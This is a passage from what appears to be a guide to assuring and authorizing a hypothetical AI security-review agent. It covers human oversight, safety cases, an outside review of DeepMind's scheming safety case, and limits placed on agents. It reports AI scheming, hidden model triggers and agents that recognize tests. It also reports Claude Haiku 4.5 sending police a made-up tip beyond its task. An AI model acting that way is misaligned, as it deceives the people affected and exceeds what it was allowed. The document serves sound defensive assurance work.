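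The effect should be weaker for analysts who check alarms, because nearly one alarm in five is real. It would be worst for anyone assigned to reread the agent's clean reports. Only about one in 1,950 of the components in those reports is flawed, so an analyst who spends half a day on each would work for more than four years, on average, between flaws. Few people could stay alert that long. The office can make flaws more common by planting some, as airports do with images of weapons.

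### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence that people and AI can share the work of a search comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish trial in which missed cancers were discovered later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

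The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years if no further screening is planned.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
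| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI arrangement also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Sánchez.

The trial mainly aimed to show that the AI arrangement did not produce many more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the data ruled out an increase above 18%. There were 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI, but the trial did not establish a decrease, since the 95% interval ran from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

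The higher detection rate is also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the following two years, so many of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms in that time. Finding them early may have helped the women, or it may have led some to have treatment they didn't need. The trial did not measure unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer.

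About 30% of cancers in screened women appear between screenings, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. These interval cancers aren't always misses, because some grow quickly after a mammogram that was truly clear. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 37, or 31%. If that share applied in Sweden, about one woman in 2,000 in each group had a cancer that a radiologist could have spotted.

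Even so, a screening programme learns about its misses much sooner than the review agent's office would, because most cancers eventually cause symptoms, while a software flaw can stay hidden for years. The trial's final publication still came more than three years after the last woman enrolled, and by then there was a newer version of its software.

A newer version can do better on known cases without catching more of the ones that were previously missed. The study of different versions found that the newer software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share remained about 45%. An office that tested a new version of the review agent only on flaws it already knew about could be misled in the same way.

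MASAI supports replacing the second human reader with AI, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. In the review agent's office, nobody looks at the 19,512 components the agent passes, so the trial is weak evidence for that arrangement. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, is closer to the separate reviews in the first table. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, which kept their verdicts free from its influence but saved them no time. A high AI score could then send a case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading.

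### Arguments for supervision

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that people must be able to understand an AI system and intervene in it, so that someone remains responsible for what it does. They would let AI act alone on routine, low-risk work but leave the final decision to a person when the risk is high. Their argument is about what control should mean, and they don't test whether supervisors catch errors.

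People often know things that the system can't read. An analyst may know that a flawed component supports an operation that night, and that isolating it immediately would do more harm than waiting until morning. The review agent reads code and settings, so it can't weigh this. The catch rates in the table don't count such decisions, although a supervisor may be most useful in making them.

Accountability is a weaker argument for checking every output, because the authorizing official accepts the residual risk whether or not an analyst looks at each report. If an analyst has to approve hundreds of reports without time to examine them, the office can blame the analyst after a failure, but the approvals won't have prevented it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for harm they lack the means to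 prevent.

Giving a person the authority to stop a system is easier to justify, because they can halt conduct that nobody thought to forbid, provided they are watching when it happens. GPT-6 Astra often generated requests for permission before its simulated attacks, but the only response was an automatic reply.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims of human supervision: taking over when the system reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the two outperform either alone. Taking over is quite easy when the review agent returns "not reviewed", because that result explicitly passes the component to an analyst. When the agent gives a flawed component a clean report, the analyst must detect the error without any sign that something is wrong.

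### Arguments against it, and the replies

Speed and volume make close supervision impractical in many settings. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps used an AI targeting system so that about twenty people could match a unit that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. This saving in labour makes such a system attractive, but it also removes the people who could have checked the output. The remaining twenty can't repeat the missing staff's work, so they have to trust most of what the system produces.

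Supervisors may also lose the skill that qualified them. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who searched patients' bowels for growths that can become cancerous. They found growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The study had no control group, so a change in patients or season may account for some of the drop. But analysts who only check alarms would similarly get little practice at finding flaws the alarms miss.

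Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why it is difficult for people to supervise automation. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare failures. Taking over also requires more skill than ordinary operation, but automation leaves the operator with less practice.

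Ben Green applied a similar objection to public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies call for, and that requiring it gives agencies a reason to adopt flawed tools. He proposed that an agency should have to show that its planned oversight works before using a tool.

A US hospital system's experience with software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, supports Green's concern. Hundreds of hospitals used the software, with clinicians responsible for every decision. Researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays and found that the software had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see one patient at a time, as Sánchez points out, so they could not easily notice how often the software was wrong overall.

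The office can partly remedy Bainbridge's problem by having analysts regularly review a few components from start to finish before they see the agent's reports. This keeps them in practice and provides a small audit. It won't make them alert to one flaw in 1,950 components, but it would help them take over if the office had to switch the agent off.

Gaube and colleagues reply more broadly that supervision can mean more than watching individual outputs. Besides the person who corrects a single result, they propose a second group that studies the system's performance over time and a third that enforces the rules. In the review agent's office, the second group could compare the catch rates on planted flaws each quarter and might find a blind spot that no analyst checking alarms could see. The sepsis software needed this kind of supervision, which outside researchers eventually provided.

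Green's demand for evidence is compatible with this reply and should apply to full automation too, because removing an ineffective supervisor doesn't make the agent better. There is a good case for automation when the task is narrow and someone has measured both missed cases and false alarms. In one trial that Sánchez describes, software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. It caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the targets the US regulator had agreed to beforehand. Where supervision is too slow or unreliable, the office can also set automatic limits on what the agent may do.

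### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also stay aware of automation bias and be able to override or stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

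The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Like checking the review agent's alarms, this protects against false matches but not missed ones, because there is no match to confirm when the system fails to recognize somebody.

These high-risk duties were to begin in August 2026, but an EU amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028.

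The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it may not apply to a tool like the review agent. An official could still use Article 14's list of abilities in the analysts' job description, but the list includes no minimum rate at which supervisors must catch errors. A provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and supervisors might still correct nothing, so the office has to measure for itself how often they catch errors.

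### Testing the people and the agent together

The office should begin by finding out who catches which errors. It can give the same 200 planted flaws, mixed with sound components, to the agent and to analysts who don't see its answers. Suppose the results are:

| | Analysts catch it | Analysts miss it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent catches it | 144 | 36 | 180 |
| Agent misses it | 6 | 14 | 20 |
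| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The analysts catch 75% of all the flaws but only six of the 20 that the agent misses, or 30%. At their overall rate, they would have caught 15. From this result, the office would learn that separate reviews leave seven flaws a year instead of 2.5. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 54%, so the testers should plant more flaws of the kinds that the agent tends to miss. They should also sort the results by kind of flaw, since analysts who are weaker overall may be much better at one kind and could take over reviewing it.

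The next test should use the arrangement the office proposes, with the same instructions, deadlines and screens. Analysts should first work with the agent for some months, because they may be more careful with an unfamiliar tool. Testers should plant flaws in the ordinary queue and randomly choose whether an analyst sees the agent's report before giving a verdict. If analysts catch fewer of the agent's misses when they see the report, the office should hide it at first. If analysts wrongly dismiss many real alarms, the office should give them more time or add a second check. The office should then compare the results with those of the agent alone, since almost any arrangement would look good compared with unaided analysts.

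Finally, the office should measure whether the supervisors overrule the agent correctly, but a simple success rate isn't enough. In the arrangement where analysts check alarms, they dismiss 407 alarms a year and are right about 398 of them, or 98%, but they still leave nine more flaws on the network than the agent would alone.

The useful figures are the share of the agent's misses that supervisors correct (c in the formula) and the share of its catches that they spoil (s). If supervisors correct 30% of the misses and spoil 2% of the catches, 8.8 flaws remain, slightly fewer than the ten that the agent misses alone. If they still correct 30% but spoil 5%, 11.5 remain. Because such a small difference determines whether supervision helps, the testers need enough cases to measure both shares.

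The supervisors may also correct none of the agent's misses. If they see 20 misses and overrule none, their true correction rate could still be as high as 14%, but the office has no evidence that it is above zero. The authorization package should then describe the agent as working alone when it passes a component, even if the procedure requires human review.

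## Building the assurance argument and making the decision

The authorizing official now has several reports on the hypothetical review agent, including its results on planted flaws, the supplier's records, and measurements of how often analysts correct it. None of these alone justifies authorizing the system. An assurance case combines them into an argument: a claim that the system is acceptable for a stated use, the steps that support the claim, and the evidence for each step. Aviation and nuclear engineers already write such documents, usually called safety cases.

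### Claims, evidence and defeaters

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe Assurance 2.0, a strict method they developed for systems whose failure can kill people. The writer of an assurance case starts with one precise claim and divides it into sub-claims until each rests on evidence. Together, the sub-claims should guarantee the claim above them. For example, if the writer concludes that the agent finds flaws in general because it finds coding errors and unsafe settings, the case also needs a claim that no other kind of flaw matters.

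Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false. The writer has to refute each defeater or list it as a residual risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the file, so a later reader with the same doubt can find the answer. The case is finished when nobody can think of credible new information that would change the conclusion.

The top claim for the review agent might be that the network will be safer over the next year with this version of the agent, used as its statement describes, than with analysts working alone.

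| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misses fewer flaws than analysts do | It caught 180 of 200 planted flaws; analysts caught 150 | Planted flaws may be easier for the agent than real ones | Open until testers compare the two |
| Theft of its findings would do less harm than its extra catches prevent | About five known flaws await repair at any time | Nobody knows how likely a theft is | Residual risk |
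| It cannot change live components | The network denies it write access, and staff failed to get round this | Somebody may change the settings later | Refuted for now; needs repeated checks |
| Nobody has planted a trigger in the model | The supplier's records; tests with altered code | A well-made trigger would survive both | Residual risk |
| It behaves in service as it did in tests | Months of use on real components | It may recognize planted flaws as tests | Partly refuted |

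Evidence about design can be stronger than evidence from tests. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't hold enough fissile material. This physical limit is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. Similarly, an agent's lack of write access is better evidence than a thousand test runs in which it had access and changed nothing.

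### How much a result adds

Assurance 2.0 separates what somebody measured from what the official wants to know. The testers measured that the agent caught 180 of 200 planted flaws. The official wants to know whether it catches about 90% of the real ones. One way to judge how well the evidence supports such a claim is to compare two probabilities:

strength of evidence = probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false

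Suppose the official knows the agent caught 90 real flaws but is unsure whether it missed 10 others or 30. A random audit of 300 passed components would find nothing 86% of the time if the agent missed 10, and 63% of the time if it missed 30. A clean audit is only 1.4 times as probable in the first case, so it barely helps the official tell the two apart. The test with planted flaws looks far stronger. A score of 180 out of 200 is about two million times as probable from an agent that catches 90% of flaws (90 of 100) as from one that catches 75% (90 of 120).

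But that ratio holds only if planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. If an agent that catches 75% of real flaws would catch 90% of the planted ones, the score is equally probable either way and the ratio falls to 1. Another 200 planted flaws of the same kind would add no evidence, so the owner should spend the money on finding out how realistic the planted flaws are.

Doubts about the sub-claims also add up. If the official is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. To be 95% sure of all five without assuming anything about how the doubts are related, the official would have to be 99% sure of each. No assessor could honestly claim to be that sure the model has no planted trigger, so the official has to accept that risk openly or limit the damage a trigger could do.

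### Warnings from safety engineering

Bloomfield and Rushby think AI assurance can fail by addressing the wrong risks, by using methods too weak for the risks it does address, or by explaining its claims badly. They report that when assurance failures have led to modern aircraft accidents, the fault was in the safety requirements, never in checking that a system met them. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the developers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. A review agent with an excellent catch rate could fail in the same way if its owner defined "exploitable flaw" too narrowly.

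They also say that testing a learned model from the outside gives very low confidence. This is fair for hidden triggers and for the failure rates of around one in a billion hours that aircraft engineers have in mind, but it is too harsh for a claim that the agent misses no more than 15% of flaws, which a test with 200 realistic planted flaws could support.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding the model with simpler parts that engineers can check thoroughly, such as a guard that inspects each output. A guard works well when checking an answer is easier than producing it. The review agent's alarms are easier to check than to produce, but its clean reports are not. A second, different reviewer would help with those reports. Bloomfield and Rushby expect such diversity to improve safety, but they warn that it is hard to say by how much.

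To avoid the third failure, they recommend that evaluators write a short "sentencing statement" for the system's users, explaining why the system is acceptable and where and how they may use it. The review agent's analysts need this statement more than they need the full case, because they have to know that a clean report makes a flaw less likely but doesn't rule one out.

### The Nimrod safety case

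On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod maritime reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish." Its writers had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The work became a box-ticking exercise that missed the key dangers, according to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that the case took four years to produce, and that earlier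 incidents should have alerted the people responsible.

The long flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed. By the 3/n rule, even 30 years without a fatal fire would only show that the fleet's yearly chance of one was below about 10%. The writers also started from the conclusion that the fleet was safe, so they had little reason to look for evidence against it. The same could happen if an office bought the review agent first and then asked its own staff to write the case for approving it. The staff could easily cite three years on the network without a known incident as evidence that the agent was "safe anyway".

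In December 2009, Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the government's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Haddon-Cave (2017) reminded a nuclear industry audience that his review had discouraged PowerPoint because slides led people to watch when they should have been thinking. The official should therefore read the argument and its defeaters before anyone gives a briefing on them.

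### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Assigning somebody to argue the other side protects more directly against a case written to confirm a conclusion. In 2026, an outside team did this with a safety case Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers don't share. To do so, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini did not have both.

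In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) applied Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. They then examined its scope, worked out for themselves how the model might do harm, checked every step of the argument and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a conclusion has not been justified.

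The scope was already a problem because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said who would use the model. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also counted only about three distinct tests among the 11 for situational awareness, because nine of them checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file.

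In one counter-case, Barrett and colleagues challenged DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do such harm. Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph supporting this, with no account of who would review the model's work, who could stop it or how fast. They added that AI works faster than an employee, can produce more than people can read, and may run as many copies with the same faults. If models also help write the software that monitors them, the monitoring may no longer be independent.

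The reviewers offered two examples of severe harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a bad software release. Both events were accidents, and DeepMind was mainly arguing about deliberate scheming, so the examples weaken its wording more than its reasoning. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Accidents are still the right comparison for the review agent, because it can issue a wrong clean report without any bad intent.

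Another counter-case was that testing the product alone is not enough. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, assessors also want evidence about the developer's methods and organization. So an assessor of the review agent would ask how the supplier approves a new version, whether its staff can report a problem without being punished, and who in the office can read the list of planted flaws. The assessor can't learn these things from a test, but they affect whether today's result will still hold next year.

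DeepMind explained the intent of its top claim before the project started and was able to comment on a draft. Its original case had also listed several of the same weaknesses, including that people might trust AI more than they trust colleagues. DeepMind considered these points important but expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that it had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

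The reviewers applied the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or had published it as research. Their review was not an independent test of Assurance 2.0, because Bloomfield is one of its inventors. The two members who used it to compare probabilities, as in the ratio above, found the discussion valuable but the results "not directly useful". The team reported its judgements in words because numbers would have been too subjective.

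Still, the review found serious gaps with about four person-months of work, roughly 80 working days. The review agent's office already spends 244 days a year checking alarms, so it could reasonably spare the time for a counter-case before its official signs off.

### When the gain from the agent disappears

The agent's top claim compares the danger from flaws that reviewers miss with the danger that the flaws they find will be stolen. A rough calculation can express both as exploited flaws per year. Suppose each missed flaw has a 2% chance of being exploited in a year. Analysts alone miss 25 flaws and the agent alone misses 10, so replacing the analysts with the agent avoids 15 × 0.02 = 0.3 exploited flaws a year.

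Now suppose a thief who copies the agent's findings gets five unrepaired flaws and exploits them all. The gain vanishes when five times the yearly chance of theft equals 0.3, which is at 6%:

break-even chance of theft = (analysts' misses − agent's misses) × chance of exploitation ÷ open flaws exposed

These inputs are invented, and the result changes a great deal when they do:

| Changed assumption | Exploited flaws avoided per year | Open flaws exposed | Break-even chance of theft |
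|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 5 | 6% |
| A missed flaw has a 1% chance of exploitation | 0.15 | 5 | 3% |
| A missed flaw has a 5% chance of exploitation | 0.75 | 5 | 15% |
| The agent really misses 21 flaws | 0.08 | 5 | 1.6% |
| Analysts check the agent's alarms, so 19 flaws remain | 0.12 | 5 | 2.4% |
| Analysts alone would miss 50 flaws | 0.80 | 5 | 16% |
| Analysts have time to review only a tenth of the components | 1.65 | 5 | 33% |
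| Repairs take 5 days instead of 20 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 25% |
| The thief strikes at the end of a 30-day review campaign | 0.30 | 60 | 0.5% |

Reviewing every component by hand would take 10,000 analyst-days a year, which few offices have. With 1,000 days, analysts would examine a tenth of the components and leave about 92 of the 100 flaws in place. Compared with that partial review, the agent is worth having unless the chance of theft exceeds about one in three. An official who instead compares it with a full human review that nobody will carry out is likely to refuse a useful tool.

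The calculation also assumes that the analysts' findings can't be stolen. Without the agent, the analysts would find 75 flaws a year and, if each took 20 days to repair, have about four on file at any time. If a thief were equally likely to copy either list, the agent would expose less than one additional flaw, and the break-even chance would rise to about 36%. But using the agent may make theft more likely, for example by adding a server or giving a supplier's staff access.

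Some omissions would instead lower the break-even chance. Five flaws may do more damage when one intruder can combine them than when they are used in five separate attacks. If the harm were twice as great, the break-even chance would fall from 6% to 3%. But a missed flaw can stay in service for years. If flaws typically stayed for three years, the agent's benefit would triple and the break-even chance would rise to 18%.

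Nobody can measure the chance of theft well enough to decide whether the agent is worth having. Ten years without a theft would only show that the yearly chance is below about 26%, and it would take 49 such years to show that it is below 6%. A careful thief also leaves no sign, so the office couldn't be sure that no theft had occurred in those years. But the office can control how long flaws wait for repair. If repairs took 12 hours, the list would hold about 0.12 flaws on average, and the agent would be worth having even if thieves copied the list twice a year. Faster repairs are therefore a better use of the office's effort than a more precise estimate of the chance of theft.

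### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it makes sense | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve as proposed | The gain survives every plausible change of assumption | An undiscovered weakness affects the whole network |
| Approve with limits | The evidence is good for part of the proposed use | Analysts keep some of the work |
| Run a trial | Experience on real components could settle an important doubt | Delay, and the work of running two reviews |
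| Refuse | The remaining harm could be severe, and no available evidence or limit would reduce it enough | The flaws that the agent would have caught stay in service |

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest considering how much harm a bad decision could do before somebody notices it, and whether the organization could recover. By this test, the review agent is a poor candidate for unlimited approval, since its misses may stay hidden for years. Refusing to approve it carries the same risk, because the flaws that tired or overworked analysts miss are just as hidden.

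A trial has to be designed carefully, even though it might appear to be the cautious choice. If analysts ignored the agent's reports for six months to keep the comparison fair, about 45 known flaws would be unrepaired by the end, and a thief would get all of them. Analysts should record their own verdict on a component, then open the agent's report and repair whatever either of them found.

Such a trial would not settle whether the agent misses 10 flaws a year or 21. Analysts who reviewed everything would find about 38 flaws in six months. The agent would catch 34 of those if its catch rate were 90% and 30 if it were 79%, and a difference of four could easily arise by chance. The trial would be better at showing whether reports arrive on time, whether the agent indicates when it can't finish, and whether analysts dismiss real alarms.

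On the evidence in this example, approval with limits is the best choice after a short trial. The agent could review code while analysts review settings, where the agent is weak. This division would leave about six flaws a year and need 2,500 analyst-days. The break-even chance of theft would be 7.6%, slightly better than with the agent alone. If the office doesn't have enough analysts, they could review the settings of only the most exposed components. The official should refuse approval if the supplier won't freeze the model or if the office can't enforce the ban on changing live components.

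### Pressures on the official

Officials making this calculation are biased toward delay. In the US military, they answer for breaches but not for delays, as Carroll explains, so asking for another document is always the safer choice for them. Silent errors make this bias worse. If the chance of theft is 1%, the agent prevents 0.3 exploited flaws a year and causes 0.05. But investigators could trace a theft to the official's signature, while nobody would blame the official for a flaw that analysts missed without the agent.

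Program managers face the opposite pressure because their superiors judge them on delivering working systems on time. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for authorization. This is one person's account and is hard to check, but it illustrates a harm that the official's incentives don't account for.

Congress has tried to correct the imbalance through the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which requires department-wide deadlines, a way to appeal, written reasons for delays and regular reports to Congress. Carroll considers it too early to tell whether officials will change their behaviour. An assurance case could help officials give honest reasons for a delay, because an unrefuted defeater is a specific reason that the owner can address.

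An official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, and often lacks deep knowledge of the technology. Carroll reports that such officials treat complete, familiar-looking paperwork as a sign of quality. The Nimrod's flawed safety case had four years of paperwork behind it, so extensive paperwork is not reliable evidence of quality.

Long queues also encourage "authorizing official shopping", in which a program looks for any official willing to take it on. Some officials have a backlog of more than a year, and there is no central directory of them, so programs ask around and tend to seek out those with a reputation for demanding less evidence. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials.

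The risk of a wrongful approval grows with the number of officials a program can approach. Suppose each of 24 officials has a 5% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe tool, and their mistakes are independent. A supplier who could approach all of them would have a 71% chance of finding at least one who approves it (1 − 0.95²⁴). In practice, officials have authority only over particular missions, so the supplier has fewer to choose from. A simple safeguard would be to require every application to disclose earlier refusals.

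Shopping for approval becomes more dangerous if one approval counts everywhere. Reusing another agency's evidence, which US officials call reciprocity, is supposed to save work, but Carroll finds that it often fails. Officials want different controls and documents, can't search one another's records, and have little to gain from relying on a colleague's work. Program teams often give up and assemble a new package.

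Carroll proposes that a valid authorization from any military or intelligence official should allow use of defined classes of systems across the services. The systems would have to meet published minimum controls and undergo continuous testing, and the rule would exclude listed missions such as nuclear command. This would remove a lot of repeated work on ordinary software. Applying the rule to the review agent would be a mistake, because the agent's error rates and the value of its findings depend on the network it searches. The most lenient official could also end up deciding for all the services.

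Carroll's account relies on documents and interviews with people who work in the system. She looked for baseline figures on how long authorization takes and found none, so her account is a better guide to where the pressures are than to how often they change a decision.

### AI as the assessor

Part of the delay comes from a shortage of assessors who understand the technology, the mission and the authorization rules. Carroll describes assessors who asked for documents about physical hardware when the system ran in the cloud. AI models are even harder for them to judge.

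Her main remedy is continuous automated red teaming, in which AI agents attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The attacks would begin once the system meets the most important controls and continue throughout its life, and the compliance staff would learn to supervise the agents. Her argument relies more on the shortage of experts than on measured results, but the success of recent models against AISI's hardened network makes it plausible. The incidents in which agents attacked real organizations are a good reason to run these tests on an isolated copy of the system.

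An AI assessor that finds little wrong gives only weak reassurance, because it may share the review agent's blind spots. If it had the same blind spots as the second agent in the earlier example, it would count only the 92 flaws the two agents found between them, 90 of which the review agent caught. It would then report a catch rate of 98% when the true rate is 90%, and running it every night would not correct the error.

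Carroll also suggests "reciprocity agents" that would collect assessment reports from across government and pass new findings to each system's red team. These could warn the review agent's owner within hours that another agency had found a way to fool the model. But they would also gather known weaknesses from many agencies in one place. Carroll recognizes this danger and would begin with unclassified, low-impact systems and permanently exclude nuclear command systems.

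Some automation is already under way. FedRAMP, the US program that assesses cloud services once for use by many agencies, regards hiring and keeping staff as its greatest risk. Its FedRAMP 20x initiative aims to replace written documents with machine-readable data, check evidence automatically and use AI to help with assessments. The initiative covers only unclassified cloud services, so it would not apply to the review agent's isolated network. Software can quickly confirm that a company has submitted a test result, but a person still has to judge whether the test was relevant.

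*An Approach for a Supporting Multi-LLM System for Automated Certification* (Muth and Margraf, 2025) reports early figures from Germany for a similar idea, a system of eight cooperating language models designed to do the repetitive parts of certification against IT-Grundschutz. IT-Grundschutz is a catalogue of security requirements maintained by Germany's information security office, the BSI, with modules for different kinds of equipment and work. A new EU directive raises the number of German organizations that need security plans from about 4,500 to 29,500, and there are too few certifiers.

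They have built and tested only the first parts, using a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and the BSI's example of a fictional company. The system found all 111 modules in the catalogue and extracted 92.2% of their requirements correctly. It then had to choose the right module for each of 87 items, such as a server or an office computer:

| What a certifier would check | Items with the right module | Items without it |
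|---|---|---|
| The first suggestion | 65 | 22 |
| The first three suggestions | 73 | 14 |
| The first five suggestions | 75 | 12 |

A certifier who chose from the five suggestions would still get 12 items wrong. An item assigned the wrong module gets the wrong list of requirements, but the finished plan may still look complete. One model in the design checks the others' answers against a required format, but a wrong module name in the right format would pass. The researchers also warn that a language model used as a judge may favour its own answers. They stress that this was not a full evaluation and leave the final decision to a qualified person. A stronger model would probably do better, but the certifier would still need to know how often it leaves out the right answer.

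AI assessment is easiest to justify where speed matters and a person can check the result. The outside review of DeepMind's case took three months. At the pace AISI has measured, models' attack skills could grow noticeably in that time. Automated attacks on access controls, servers and logs can run again after every update. People should still decide whether the top claim is the right one, whether the planted flaws are realistic and which defeaters the official may accept.

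An assessor's independence depends partly on who pays it and partly on how it works. Another company's AI assessor may make the same mistakes as the review agent, even though that company has no stake in the agent's success, while an analyst from the owner's office makes different mistakes but may want the project to go ahead. Calling an assessor independent proves little, since the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser and still missed the key dangers. The authorizing official should choose the assessor, as the Risk Management Framework allows, and should not use one built on the review agent's own model to measure the agent's misses.

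The official can test an assessor's competence with planted faults, much as airports test their screeners. A separate team could prepare 20 evidence packages, each with one serious fault, such as a model fingerprint that doesn't match or a test whose answers the agent could read. If the assessor finds 12 of the 20 faults, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 78%. The official would then know that the assessor may well have missed something serious even when their report is favourable, and could ask for a second assessment that uses a different method.

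## Conditions, monitoring and renewal after approval

An official who approves the hypothetical review agent with limits writes those limits into the authorization as conditions. Some conditions keep an error small even if nobody notices it, and others help people notice it. In several incidents that came to light in 2026, AI developers took about two to seven months to notice what their own agents had done.

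### Limits on what the agent can do

Under least privilege, the review agent might get read access to one component at a time, a login that expires when the review ends, and a test area that staff delete afterwards. An intruder who took over the agent would reach one component instead of 20,000.

Listing what an agent may do is safer than listing what it may not. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. A technical rule that let the model read pages but send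 nothing would have blocked the tip, even if nobody had anticipated that the model might submit a form.

The official can give the agent more freedom where staff can undo its actions. An analyst can reconnect a component that the agent wrongly isolates, but if the agent deletes the component's data, they may be impossible to restore. A clean report is also partly reversible if the office keeps the record, because a better reviewer can examine the component again.

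Two people should approve any irreversible action, such as copying the list of findings off the network. If each approver accepts one bad request in ten and they judge independently, one bad request in 100 gets through, but the rate stays close to one in ten if the second person usually follows the first. The office should also keep such requests rare, because people who approve dozens a day are likely to stop reading them.

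Network isolation should be tested as well as documented in a diagram. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Anthropic wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") because a claim that there is no internet access may turn out to be false.

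These limits restrain the agent, but they have no effect on the ten flaws it misses. To limit the harm from those flaws, the owner has to restrict which components can communicate with each other. If every component can communicate with every other, an intruder who exploits one missed flaw may reach all 20,000. If the owner divides the network into 20 closed sections of 1,000 components, the intruder reaches only 5% of the components. If the ten missed flaws are scattered at random, 12 of the 20 sections will, on average, contain none of them.

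### Runtime assurance

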